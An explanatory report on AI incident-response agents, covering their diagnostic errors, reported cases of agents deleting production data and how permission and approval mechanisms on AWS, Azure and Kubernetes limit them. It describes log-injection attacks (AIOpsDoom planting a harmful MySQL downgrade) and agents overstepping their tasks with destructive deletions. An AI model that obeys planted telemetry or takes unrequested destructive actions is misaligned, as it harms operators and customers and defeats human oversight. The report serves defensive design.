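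Models that used tools to explore the map step by step were often no more accurate than those that received everything at once, and the smaller ones did worse. Removing metrics made the models worse at locating faults, and removing logs made them worse at identifying the fault type. But they often did better without traces, which were plentiful and distracted them from rarer signals. Administrators therefore can't assume that giving an agent more data will improve its diagnoses.

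Riddell and colleagues also had GPT-5 label 16 kinds of reasoning error in about 3,000 runs. Four of them went with wrong answers most clearly:

- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of the listed reasoning errors was present. This is a correlation, and difficult faults may cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The list of errors is probably less dated, because human engineers make the same ones.

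All three studies tested simpler conditions than those in production. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a newer test that runs continuously, points out that earlier tests used recorded telemetry or dealt with one fault at a time. In production, faults can overlap, and a new release may introduce another fault while the agent is still working on the first. This could lower accuracy, though stronger models could raise it.

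### From a wrong diagnosis to an outage

At Amazon's online shop, as at Meta, someone acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon says only one of them involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let one user's error spread too far. Fortune also reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

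An agent with permission to act can carry out its own diagnosis without an engineer. In InfoQ's account, a firewall rule exhausted a database's connections. An agent that blamed the database might restart it, which would cut off the customers whose connections still worked, while the firewall would go on blocking the others. The restart could also erase evidence, such as the list of open connections. It would also produce new errors, which the agent might mistake in its next round for further signs of a failing database.

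A rough formula shows what matters. Suppose an agent handles $N$ incidents and diagnoses a share $d$ of them correctly. It acts on a share $a$ of its wrong diagnoses, and a share $h$ of those actions does harm. The expected number of harmful repairs is

$$N(1-d)\,a\,h$$

With *SREGym*'s best diagnosis rate, $d = 0.726$, an agent that handles 100 incidents misdiagnoses about 27. If it always acts, and we assume that one wrong repair in ten does harm, it makes about three harmful repairs. Better models raise $d$, and an approver who catches half of the mistakes halves $a$. Limits on permissions lower $h$, because the agent can no longer make the worst changes. The formula leaves out harmful repairs that follow a correct diagnosis, so the real number would be somewhat higher.

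The deletions fit this pattern too. At PocketOS, the agent treated a credential mismatch as a reason to delete storage. At DataTalks.Club, it was clearing up duplicates that an earlier mistake had created. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, whereas a person stops and asks for help. The July case is a counterexample because the agent stopped and reported the loss, but Prisma had already emptied the tables, so the report could help only with recovery.

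### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. The best known is probably the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors gather press articles and other accounts of each case. It has entries for PocketOS, the Kiro outage and the July deletion. Such a collection can show that a kind of failure happens, how it unfolded and which safeguard was missing. The same safeguards are missing in one deletion after another, such as a narrowly scoped credential or a backup that the same command could not delete.

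The entries vary in quality, though. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), on the July deletion, lists the developer's own post and two articles on other websites, but these are not three independent accounts. One of the articles dates the deletion to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. For the Kiro outage, AI Incident Database's *Report 7563* (2026) reproduces a blog post that presents the AI's decision as the established cause, which Amazon disputes. In its own title, the database more carefully describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated".

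Entries can also leave out how a case ended. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) covers the DataTalks.Club case. According to its AI-written summary, Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. However, AWS had restored the database more than a week before the entry's date.

Collections of incidents can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the runs that caused none. Ten deletions would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had worked on production databases 10,000 times, and one in ten million if they had done so 100 million times. The number of deletions is uncertain too, because a developer with a personal website may post about a loss on Reddit, while a bank would probably not disclose one. The collections also leave out databases that people delete without AI, so they can't be used to test Amazon's claim that any tool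 or person might have caused its outage.

A company can count its own agent's runs, including the uneventful ones, but it needs many of them. If an agent has made $n$ repairs without doing harm, the highest rate of harm $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with that record (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

InfoQ's practitioners wanted at least 100 approved repairs before they let their agent act alone. A hundred repairs without a failure would still be consistent with a harmful repair about once in 33 attempts. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 repairs without a failure. Both estimates assume that future incidents resemble past ones and that the agent stays the same, so a new model or a broader role would weaken the evidence. Approved repairs are also poor evidence about the ones engineers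 rejected. To learn what its agent would do alone, a company would also need to count the rejected proposals and work out how many would have done harm.

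## How can the agent's authority be tied to the person who asks?

A company can tie the agent's authority to the person who asks by letting the agent use a permission only if the person has it, the agent has it and the task needs it. OAuth token exchange, Kubernetes impersonation and filtering at retrieval can each enforce part of this rule. Azure SRE Agent's on-behalf-of authorization instead adds an administrator's permissions to the agent's own. The rule can't cover an investigation that an alarm starts, because nobody asked for it, so the agent needs its own identity with narrow permissions for that work.

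### The intersection rule

Let $P(u)$ be what the asker may do, $P(g)$ what the agent may do and $N(t)$ what task $t$ needs. The agent may then use only

$$E(u,g,t) = P(u) \cap P(g) \cap N(t)$$

Everything in $E$ is also in $P(u)$, so the asker can't use the agent to see or do anything they couldn't already. This closes the authority gap as long as the company applies the same rule to scheduled tasks and anything else the person sets up for later.

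Suppose a reader and an engineer both ask why the shop's checkout is slow. A payroll job has taken most of the connections to a database that the shop and payroll applications share. The agent has permission to view pods and logs in the shop and payroll namespaces and to restart pods in shop. Diagnosing the slowdown requires viewing pods and logs in both namespaces.

| | Reader | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
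| The person may | View pods in shop | View pods and logs in shop and payroll, restart pods in shop |
| The agent may use | View pods in shop | View pods and logs in shop and payroll |
| Likely answer | The checkout pods are running and the cause is unknown | A payroll job is using up the database connections |

The engineer and the agent are both allowed to restart pods, but the rule withholds that permission because finding a cause doesn't require a restart. A user with limited read access gets a worse answer because the agent can't read some of the evidence. The agent should at least tell them that it couldn't read everything, or they may see healthy pods and assume nothing is wrong.

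$N(t)$ is the hardest of the three sets to define. Platforms store the person's and the agent's permissions as roles, but InfoQ's practitioners found that an investigation's needs are hard to predict. If the model chooses the permissions, text planted in a log could cause it to choose more than the task needs. A company could fix the permissions for each type of task, for example by allowing every diagnosis to read one application and its known dependencies. Even if those permissions are too broad, the agent can't exceed the asker's own permissions.

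Services with broad access failed to tie their authority to the person asking before AI agents arrived. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud that security instructors Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported in February 2024. The service uses extensive privileges to scan many customers' accounts, and under certain conditions it could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

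### Tokens that name the person and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an extension called token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that suits a particular task. An incident agent could use it like this:

1. The engineer logs in to the agent's chat, and the software around the model receives a token that identifies them.
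2. The software sends this token to the authorization server, which issues tokens for the company. It adds the agent's own token, the name of the service it wants to reach and the access it wants, such as reading logs.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The engineer's token may also contain a "may_act" field, which lists who is allowed to act for them.
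4. The server issues a new token, and the agent attaches it to its request to the log service.

The new token could contain these fields:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://logs.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "incident-agent" },
  "scope": "logs.read",
  "exp": 1796428860
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, "sub" is the engineer, "act" is the agent and "exp" is the expiry time. The log service checks these fields and can record both the engineer and the agent in its audit log. If one agent passes work to another, the token can also list the earlier agents, but the service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow the request.

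The agent's own token is optional in this exchange. If the software leaves it out, the new token identifies only the engineer, and the log service's audit log would show the engineer reading payroll logs even when the agent read them. A company that wants to know which of them acted should therefore require both tokens.

Token exchange doesn't apply the intersection rule by itself. Jones and colleagues define how to request a token and leave the policy to each company. A log service could receive a token that names both the engineer and the agent, yet check only the engineer's permissions. To enforce the rule, either the authorization server has to grant only the access that both have, or the log service has to check both sets of permissions.

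A token request can also be broader than it looks. If an agent lists "read" and "write" along with the log service and the cluster in one request, it is asking for both kinds of access at both places. An agent that needs to read logs and change one thing in the cluster should request a separate token for each.

In the standard's examples, one token lasts a minute and another an hour. A short lifetime matters because the new token isn't tied to the one it came from. If the company cancels the engineer's login during an incident, a token the agent already has may keep working until it expires.

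Support is also uneven. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed additional standard, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent across token types. If a company's agent uses several services, the agent's name may therefore appear in some services' logs and only the person's in others.

### Kubernetes impersonation

In a Kubernetes cluster, the agent can send a request with its own credential and a header that names the person it is acting for, such as "Impersonate-User: jane@example.com". According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the API server authenticates the agent and checks that it may impersonate Jane. The server then replaces the agent's identity with hers and decides whether Jane may make the request. The audit log records the agent as the user and Jane as the impersonated user.

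If Jane gets her permissions through a group, the agent must also send the group's name, and the API server checks that the agent may use it. The software around the model should fill in the user and group headers from Jane's login. If the model could choose the name, planted text might lead it to choose an administrator's name.

An administrator can restrict the original "impersonate" permission to certain people, but the agent can then do everything those people can do, in every namespace, so its authority is $P(u)$ with no limit from the agent's side. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user called "clark" is not allowed to empty a machine of its pods, but he succeeds by impersonating "superman" in the most powerful group. *KEP-5284* (2025), the Kubernetes design document for a narrower kind of impersonation, notes that the project strongly discourages giving the original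 permission to automated programs for this reason.

The narrower kind, constrained impersonation, requires the agent to have two permissions. One lets it impersonate a particular person, and the other lists what it may do while impersonating them. The person must be allowed to do the same thing. These rules, in a role for the shop namespace, form such a list:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
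  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:get", "impersonate-on:user-info:list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:get"]
```

If the agent may also impersonate the reader and the engineer, it can fetch the shop's logs for the engineer but not for the reader, who isn't allowed to see them. It can't restart a pod for either of them. The list replaces $P(g)$ in the intersection rule, and the agent's service account needs no direct access to pods or logs.

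A sample audit entry from Kubernetes shows an administrator trying to list pods while impersonating a user called "panda". The API server refuses because panda can't list pods, even though the administrator can. An incident agent with broad permissions would likewise be refused if it impersonated a user with read-only access and tried to make a change.

The list of actions applies to everyone the agent may impersonate. An administrator can't let the agent read pods for one person and create Secrets for another without allowing both actions for both people. This weakness is modest because each person still needs their own permission for the action.

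A bigger risk is that an administrator adds the new rules without removing the agent's old "impersonate" permission. If the new checks fail, the API server falls back to the old permission and allows the impersonation, so the new rules limit nothing. The audit log can reveal this mistake because only entries for constrained impersonation include the "impersonationConstraint" field.

Constrained impersonation has been in beta, and on by default, since version 1.36 in April 2026. It was not among the features that Kubernetes (2026) listed as becoming stable in version 1.37 in August. The target in the design document is a stable release in version 1.38, due on 16 December. That looks unlikely, because Bisi (2026) reported in *Kubernetes Security* on 4 December that the feature was still in beta and that its tracking issue was labelled "rotten", one step beyond "stale". Companies can use the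 feature now, but its details may still change.

### Filtering before the data reaches the model

If some of the agent's sources support neither mechanism, the software that fetches data for the model can apply the asker's permissions itself. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Johnson and Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several of AWS's security products, advise companies to do this by limiting each query to what the user may see and filtering the results before they reach the model. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, the agent shouldn't be able to fetch it for them.

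Telling the model to keep payroll data from the reader is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the data from the model. Johnson and Rittenhouse warn that such instructions can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", whereas no follow-up question can extract payroll logs that the model never received.

In this design, the software sends the query along with the asker's verified identity, and either the data store or a filter in front of it checks what the asker may see. A store that makes the check can record the asker's name in its audit log. But if the filter fetches everything under the agent's account and then discards some of it, the store's log shows only the agent, so the filter has to keep its own record of who asked and what it removed. Limiting the query is safer than filtering the results, because a bug in the filter can't expose data that the store never released.

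The check has to cover every route by which information reaches the model. HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem* recommends passing the user's permissions along the whole chain when agents call one another, since each agent often works with its own permissions. The check also has to cover an agent's memory. If an agent stores what it learned about payroll while helping the engineer and later recalls it for the reader, the information bypasses the filter.

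Combined figures are harder to filter. A chart of connections to the shared database contains no payroll records, but a reader could still infer that a large payroll job runs every Thursday night. The company has to decide whether this disclosure matters.

### Azure SRE Agent borrows an administrator's permissions

The phrase "on-behalf-of" suggests that an agent has only the permissions of the person it is working for. Azure SRE Agent's version starts from the agent's own permissions. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks the agent to scale a container app, which means changing how many copies of it run:

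1. The agent tries the command under its managed identity. If that identity has the necessary role, the agent doesn't need to borrow anything.
2. If Azure refuses the command for lack of permission, the agent reports the error and displays a "Grant permissions" button. This differs from the "Approve action" button, which appears when the agent has the permission but needs approval to use it.
3. An administrator of the agent clicks the button. They must have a work or school account, because personal Microsoft accounts can't lend permissions.
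4. The agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials.

With $a$ as the administrator, the agent can draw on

$$P(g) \cup P(a)$$

during the task. This is a union, and the asker's permissions don't appear in it. Borrowing begins only where the agent's own authority ends, so it can't reduce the agent to the reader's level.

The arrangement instead lets a company give the agent only the lower permission level and temporarily grant more access when a repair needs it. Most of the power to change production stays with people until an administrator has considered a particular request. The arrangement works the same way for chats, scheduled tasks and alarm-triggered incidents.

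How long the agent can use an administrator's permissions depends on the task. For a single command, Microsoft says the agent doesn't retain the permissions and returns to its own identity when the operation is complete. For a "deep investigation", Microsoft says the agent reuses the administrator's token for every operation in that task. Azure stores the encrypted token on the approval record, and the agent can't use it for other tasks or sessions.

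An administrator who clicks "Grant permissions" during a deep investigation may lend the agent more authority than they expect, because the token also covers later steps, including ones the agent hadn't chosen yet. If the agent then reads a planted diagnosis, it could act on it with the administrator's permissions. An administrator with broad rights has good reason to run the one command themselves instead.

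### Alarms, shared channels and powerful askers

An alarm has no permissions, so there is no $P(u)$ for the intersection rule to use. A company could treat the engineer on call as the asker, but the agent would need a credential that works while the engineer is asleep. OAuth allows this through a "refresh token", which a program can exchange for new tokens when the user isn't present. The agent would then hold lasting authority in the engineer's name, and the logs might list the engineer as responsible for steps they never saw. An outsider who can trigger the alarm with faulty requests could also cause the agent to use that authority. Giving the agent its own identity with narrow permissions is a better choice for these investigations.

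Shared channels cause a different problem. The agent may check the engineer's permissions correctly and then post the answer where the reader can see it. If $V$ is everyone who can read the channel, a post that reveals nothing new to any of them can draw only on

$$P(g) \cap N(t) \cap \bigcap_{v \in V} P(v)$$

In a channel of fifty people, the agent may post only what every member is allowed to see. That will often be too little to explain an incident. The agent could instead post that it has finished and link to the findings, as long as the linked page checks each visitor's permissions.

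On Azure, Microsoft lets even an SRE Agent Reader open the agent's conversations, so a link to one wouldn't provide that check. A Reader could presumably also see anything the agent read with an administrator's borrowed permissions and quoted there.

The rule also does little when the person asking has broad permissions. If a cluster administrator asks about the checkout, $P(u)$ covers everything, and only the agent's permissions and the task limit what the agent can do. Telemetry injection then remains almost as dangerous as before, because whoever planted the text can exploit the administrator's permissions. The agent therefore needs its own limit that applies no matter who is asking. Microsoft's identity service sets such a limit. It lets users allow an agent to read their own mailboxes, but blocks agents from privileges that reach across the whole organisation or involve administrative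 control.

An engineer on call, by contrast, may need to see more than usual. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from looking into systems that the engineer can't open. A company can avoid this by temporarily enlarging $P(u)$, for example with a role that lets the engineer read payroll logs until the shift ends. The engineer can then check the agent's evidence directly, which they couldn't do if only the agent had access. But they can also read those logs for other reasons, so a company may prefer to grant the role only once an incident has begun.

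### A separate, narrow identity

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, with only the permissions that all its users have. If $P(g) \subseteq P(u)$ for every user $u$, the authority gap is empty without any check on who is asking. For example, a team could run an agent that reads only the shop's pods and logs, and open it only to engineers who can read them too. The agent could respond to alarms as well as questions, and its actions would be logged under its own identity. It would also be simpler to test, because its access would be the same whoever asked.

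This agent would miss the cause of the slow checkout, since it couldn't see payroll. Someone would have to ask the payroll team or its agent. The company would also have to keep the list of people who can use the agent consistent with the list of people who can read the shop's logs. If it removes an engineer from the second list but forgets the first, the engineer can still read the logs through the agent.

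Splitting one agent into specialised sub-agents doesn't necessarily narrow their access. msandbu (2026) explains in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* that sub-agents in Azure SRE Agent share the main agent's identity, so one built only for the shop would have the same access as the others. A company that wants separate permissions there needs separate agents. Amazon's IAM for Agents, by contrast, gives each sub-agent its own permissions.

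Even an agent with a narrow identity holds a standing credential between incidents. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* describes a trade-off for Azure SRE Agent between human review, which makes an agent safer but limits its autonomy, and standing credentials, which preserve autonomy but increase risk. Hartman adds that an agent's credentials for different services may each be narrow but together give it more access than an ordinary service account would have.

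Hartman therefore proposes that an agent keep its own identity but get its permissions one step at a time. In his example, the agent receives a token that can only read AWS metrics and expires after 60 seconds. It has to make new requests to query a database, open a ticket or send a Slack message. An attacker who misleads the agent during the first step can read only the metrics. Hartman wrote the draft standard he is promoting and describes it as at an early stage.

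His design enforces $P(g) \cap N(t)$. He describes checks on the agent's identity, the service, the access requested and whether the request fits the agent's usual behaviour, but not on the asker's permissions. A reader who isn't allowed to see the metrics could still learn from the agent what they show. To prevent this, the company would have to add the asker's permissions to the check or let only people who may see the metrics use the agent. Restricting who may use the agent and view its threads is more practical on a platform that can't check each asker, such as Azure SRE Agent when it works under its managed identity.

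## How can the agent be allowed one change at a time?

A platform can limit an incident agent to one change at a time by issuing a temporary credential for each approved change, valid only for that operation on that resource. AWS DevOps Agent works this way, although an operator can also give a broader approval that lasts up to four hours. The credential limits the damage a bad change can do, but the approver still has to judge whether the change is the right one, and a plausible but wrong diagnosis can mislead the approver too.

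### From proposal to credential

Classmethod's August test of directed actions, the changes that AWS's agent makes at an operator's request, shows how this works. An application had failed because its network lacked a route to a NAT gateway, which connects private machines to the internet. The repair took five steps:

1. **Ceiling.** An administrator registers a second role for each AWS account that the agent may change, then switches on "agent actions". The role sets the most the agent could ever do in that account. Without such a role, the agent can't make changes there.
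2. **Proposal.** The agent investigates under its read-only role and writes a repair plan, in this case to add the route. When the operator asks it to carry out the plan, it pauses and requests approval. According to AWS, the request shows the exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it.
3. **Approval.** The operator clicks "Approve". AWS records the approval and the action under that operator's name in CloudTrail, its log of API calls.
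4. **Credential.** AWS issues temporary credentials for the second role and attaches a session policy, a limit that can only narrow what the role allows.
5. **Execution.** The agent adds the route with those credentials and checks whether the application has recovered.

A session policy for this repair could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
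      "Action": "ec2:CreateRoute",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:route-table/rtb-0a1b2c3d"
    }
  ]
}
```

With this credential, the agent can add routes to one routing table and do nothing else. If the agent tries to stop a server because of a planted log entry, AWS refuses the request.

### Role, list and session policy

AWS also keeps a list of the operations that directed actions support, and the agent can build a session policy only from that list. Let $R$ be what the role allows, $L$ the operations on AWS's list and $S$ what the session policy allows. A change $x$ can run only if

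$$x \in R \cap L \cap S$$

| Attempted change | Role | AWS's list | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the approved route | Allows it | Includes it | Allows it | Runs |
| Add a route to a different table | Allows it | Includes it | Does not allow it | Fails |
| Add a firewall rule (in the August test) | Allows it | Does not include it | Cannot allow it | Fails |
| Add the approved route under a role that covers only restarts | Does not allow it | Includes it | Allows it | Fails |

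The customer writes the role, AWS maintains the list, and the operator's approval determines the session policy. So even if the agent misleads the operator, the operator can't approve anything outside the role and the list.

The firewall rule in the table comes from Classmethod's other scenario. The tester deleted the rule that let an application reach its database and asked the agent to investigate. The agent's plan included the operation that would restore the rule, and the role allowed that operation, but AWS blocked it because it was not on the list. An engineer would have had to restore the rule by hand.

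That was inconvenient, but this operation calls for caution because it can open a database to the whole internet as well as restore a missing rule. AWS may have added it to the list since, because AWS's command reference uses it as an example of an operation that an operator might approve. AWS maintains the list, so the agent may gain abilities without the customer deciding to grant them, unless the customer's role rules them out.

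### A role that allows almost everything

Customers can write the second role's permissions themselves or use AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. This policy allows every action on every resource, except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities, credentials and resource sharing. It then restores eight read-only permissions from those services, such as listing roles. A customer who uses this policy relies almost entirely on AWS's list and the operator to limit the agent.

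AWS says the role sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions and is "not a standing grant", in a passage that Classmethod quotes. That holds as long as Amazon's software composes each session policy correctly and the operator approves sensibly. A narrower role would still limit the agent if both failed. For example, a team whose incidents mostly call for route changes and restarts could allow only those operations on only the shop's resources.

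If the role used for a repair is too narrow, the approved repair fails and an engineer has to make the change. This is less harmful than a read role that is too narrow, which can lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis. The person who approved the change is already awake and may be able to make it.

The role also needs a trust policy, which determines who may assume it. Since 14 October, AWS has offered a template whose trust policy includes conditions that guard against the confused deputy problem. Without them, another AWS customer might be able to get the shared service to use a role that isn't theirs.

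### Changes that stay forbidden after approval

The agent refuses three kinds of operation even if the role allows them and the operator approves.

AWS wants operators to use their own credentials to delete resources, including servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions and stacks (groups of resources that AWS creates together). The operator then has to name the target themselves, and the log shows that they made the request. AWS's ready-made role allows deletion, so this rule matters even for customers who accept the defaults.

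A permissions boundary is a limit that an administrator sets on a role's permissions, and the role can't exceed it whatever its own policy allows. An agent that could edit permissions boundaries could remove a limit on itself.

Many AWS services run programs under a role that the customer passes to them. Suppose the agent may start servers but not read payroll data. If it could start a server with a payroll role attached, a program on that server could read the data, and the agent's session policy wouldn't apply to the program. Permission to create pods causes the same problem in Kubernetes.

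The ready-made role already excludes the permissions to change boundaries and pass roles, so those two rules mainly protect customers who write their own broader role.

An agent banned from deleting resources can still destroy data by changing settings. For example, a storage rule that expires files after one day destroys the files without deleting the bucket. Because the agent's own software enforces the ban, a cautious customer can also leave the permissions to delete resources and to change such settings out of the agent's role.

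### Approvals that cover more than one change

An approval can cover one change or many. AWS's *ApprovalAction* documentation page gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples of the buttons an operator might see. According to AWS's command reference, a single-use approval covers one call, while a reusable one covers every call that matches a pattern for a set time of up to four hours.

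The pattern must specify the operation and the resource, but the resource can include a wildcard. If twelve routing tables lack the same route, one approval with a wildcard saves eleven interruptions, but it also lets the agent add routes to any other matching table without asking again. The operator can also specify other details of the call, such as where the route leads. Otherwise, the approval would presumably cover a route that sends traffic to the wrong place.

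A broad approval gives the agent a small standing permission during an incident, while it is still reading logs that outsiders can write to. When a repair needs several different operations, running the plan in stages and approving the exact change at each stage is safer.

Session policies also work only inside AWS. On 20 November, AWS expanded directed actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. In those services, each connection's permissions limit what the agent can do, and AWS can't attach a session policy to a GitHub token. A connection that can write to every code repository keeps that permission between approvals.

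The company also has to decide who may approve requests, because AWS's ready-made policy for web app users lets people approve their own. Since 25 November, customers have been able to use "access profiles" to give different groups of users different IAM roles, so a company should be able to reserve approval for its incident commanders. Approval is also an API operation, so a program with the right permission can submit it. If a company connects a second agent to that operation, the agent may approve a change that no person has looked at.

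### Review and Autonomous modes on Azure

In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent also waits for an Administrator's approval before it changes Azure resources. In Microsoft's example, the agent proposes to restart a slow app and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

Unlike AWS's agent, the Azure agent runs an approved command with all of its managed identity's roles, or with an administrator's permissions through on-behalf-of authorization. Microsoft doesn't describe a list of supported operations like Amazon's. Azure's command-line tool, which the agent uses, has commands for deleting resources, so an Administrator can presumably approve a deletion that AWS's agent would refuse. Azure therefore relies more on the Administrator's judgment and on the roles the company gave the identity beforehand.

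Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without asking, for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. It recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. But Autonomous is the default for incident response plans, so a customer who accepts the default for a plan that covers production lets the agent act on production incidents without asking. A read-only mode is also available for agents that should never act.

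Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve. This is sensible for tasks like restarting a test server, but for production, a few weeks may provide very little evidence. If an Administrator has approved ten restarts and none did harm, the true rate of harmful restarts could still be as high as 26%, by the calculation used above for InfoQ's hundred repairs. An Administrator who approves every request may also have stopped reading them.

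### Repairs as code changes

An agent can also leave production alone and have its repair proposed as a pull request, as in AWS's Kiro CLI example.

The reviewer sees the exact lines that would change next to the existing ones. Automated tests can run before anyone decides whether to approve the change, and the repository keeps the previous version in case the repair fails. An attacker who steals the investigating agent's credentials gains less, because those credentials don't allow changes to production.

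This method also keeps the code consistent with the running system. Many companies define their networks and servers in files, and a tool such as Terraform builds them from those files. If an agent adds a missing route directly, the files still describe a network without it, and the next deployment may remove it. An engineer who approves a direct repair should make the same change in the files afterwards.

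But some repairs, such as restarting a frozen program or moving traffic away from a failing machine, aren't code changes. Tests and deployment also take time while customers wait. Directed actions suit these cases better, but a wrong setting that will matter again later should be corrected through a pull request.

The pipeline also becomes a more valuable target for attackers, because it has the production access that the agent lacks and will deploy whatever a reviewer lets through. At Cline, the agent that sorted issues couldn't publish software, but it shared temporary files with a pipeline that could.

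### What the approver can check

The AWS and Azure requests both describe the action the agent would take. To judge whether the agent should take it, the approver also needs a correct diagnosis, which usually comes from the agent too.

Pasquini and colleagues' AIOpsDoom attack plants false diagnoses in logs. An attacker can't know whether a person will check the harmful remedies, so they designed each one to pass human review by resembling a common, valid repair. In one example, the attacker sends requests containing text that recommends downgrading to version 5.5 of MySQL, a database program. A hundred requests for a page that doesn't exist then set off an alarm. The agent reads the planted text and proposes the downgrade to solve a "compatibility problem". Version 5.5 has a known security flaw that the attacker can use.

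The approver of that request would see an accurate description of the change. Going back to an earlier version is a very common repair, and the request would probably include steps for undoing the change. To spot the attack, the approver would have to ask whether the compatibility problem exists, or look up the flaws in version 5.5.

This is harder when the agent adds true details, such as the web server version in one test run. An approver who checked the version would have found it correct, and people often judge an explanation by checking the part that is easiest to check.

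A check after the repair may not help either. AWS's agent confirms afterwards that the problem has gone, but in an attack like this one the attacker causes the errors and can stop sending bad requests once the downgrade is complete. The errors then disappear, and the repair looks successful.

An approver can judge the cause better by opening the log entry behind the diagnosis, rather than relying on the agent's summary, and asking who could have written it. If the only evidence for a compatibility problem is text from a stranger's web request, that is enough reason to refuse. If the approval request showed this entry next to the "Approve" button and labeled any text from outside, the approver wouldn't have to search for it.

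### Haste and habit

During an outage, the engineer is under strong pressure to approve the agent's repair. New Relic puts the average cost of high-impact outages at $74 million a year per business. If the engineer spends ten minutes checking a sound repair, everyone sees the extra downtime, but it may be months before anyone notices that an approved repair weakened a security setting.

Frequent requests also wear down an engineer's attention in quieter periods. If a proper check takes five minutes and the agent asks forty times in a shift, checking every request would take more than three hours, so the engineer will probably start to skim. If the first thirty-nine requests were harmless, skimming will seem to have worked. This approval fatigue is worst with an agent that is nearly always right, because the engineer gets very little practice at finding mistakes.

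A second approver helps less than one might expect, because both people read the same explanation from the same agent, and a detail that reassures the first is likely to reassure the second. If each misses half of the bad proposals, both will probably miss more than the quarter expected if their misses were independent. Asking the second person to examine the telemetry before seeing the proposal would make their judgment more independent, but it would add delay.

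The available figures give only indirect evidence of how many bad proposals approvers catch in practice. In a survey by New Relic, 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code as higher in quality at review time, while 78% reported more incidents after deployment. This suggests that reviewers approve faults they can't see in the code. But the survey collected leaders' impressions, not a catch rate, and companies that use AI may release more code, which would bring more incidents even with equally good review.

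A company can measure how often its approvers catch bad proposals by including some in drills, run on a copy of the system where an approval does no harm. The drills need a fairly large number of bad proposals, because if engineers catch ten out of twenty, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Some should give a false cause with true supporting details, because testing only obviously destructive commands would make the approvers look better than they are.

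### Automatic checks

Software doesn't tire, so some vendors want it to check the agent's actions instead. At the launch of AWS Greenlight in December 2026, Amazon's cloud chief Matt Garman argued that small error rates add up. As ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The exact figure is slightly higher:

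$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. It therefore overestimates how often incident agents fail, since they can sometimes notice a failed repair and undo it. Still, nobody will carefully approve 1,000 steps one by one.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that blocks all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as security standards, repair guides and records of the agent's earlier calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a branch of mathematical logic, to find conflicting rules and any routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Software outside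 the agent then checks every call against the rules, so a misled model can't switch the check off.

The mathematics can establish that a call complies with the rules, but not that the rules are complete or that the diagnosis is right. If a company's rules allow database downgrades during incidents, the planted MySQL repair complies. A rule against versions with known security flaws would stop it, but someone has to think of it. Drafting rules from past calls could also turn a bad habit in the records into a permission unless the reviewer notices. Greenlight is in preview, and its early users are mostly still planning how to use it.

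AWS's agent can also automatically review each pull request against the production environment, including whether access policies will let the change work and whether the right alarms exist. Its verdicts range from "Standard Deployment" to "BLOCK" and include "Insufficient Data", so the reviewer at least knows when the check was inconclusive. However, if the same product diagnosed the incident, its review may repeat any mistake it made in the diagnosis.

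### Approval still stops what nobody asked for

Approval is still useful. It works poorly when the agent proposes a plausible repair for a misdiagnosed problem, but many of the worst accidents did not happen that way. At PocketOS, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. A request to approve a deletion would have startled Crane, who would have had good reason to refuse it even without knowing that the volume held production data.

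An approver can recognise such a request without knowing the incident's real cause, because the request doesn't fit the task. The approver would catch an agent that answers a question about slow payments by asking to change who can log in the same way. This check is less reliable when the operation has a misleading name, as with Prisma's "diff" command, or when the approver has lost track of earlier steps, as Grigorev had before he let the agent run "terraform destroy".

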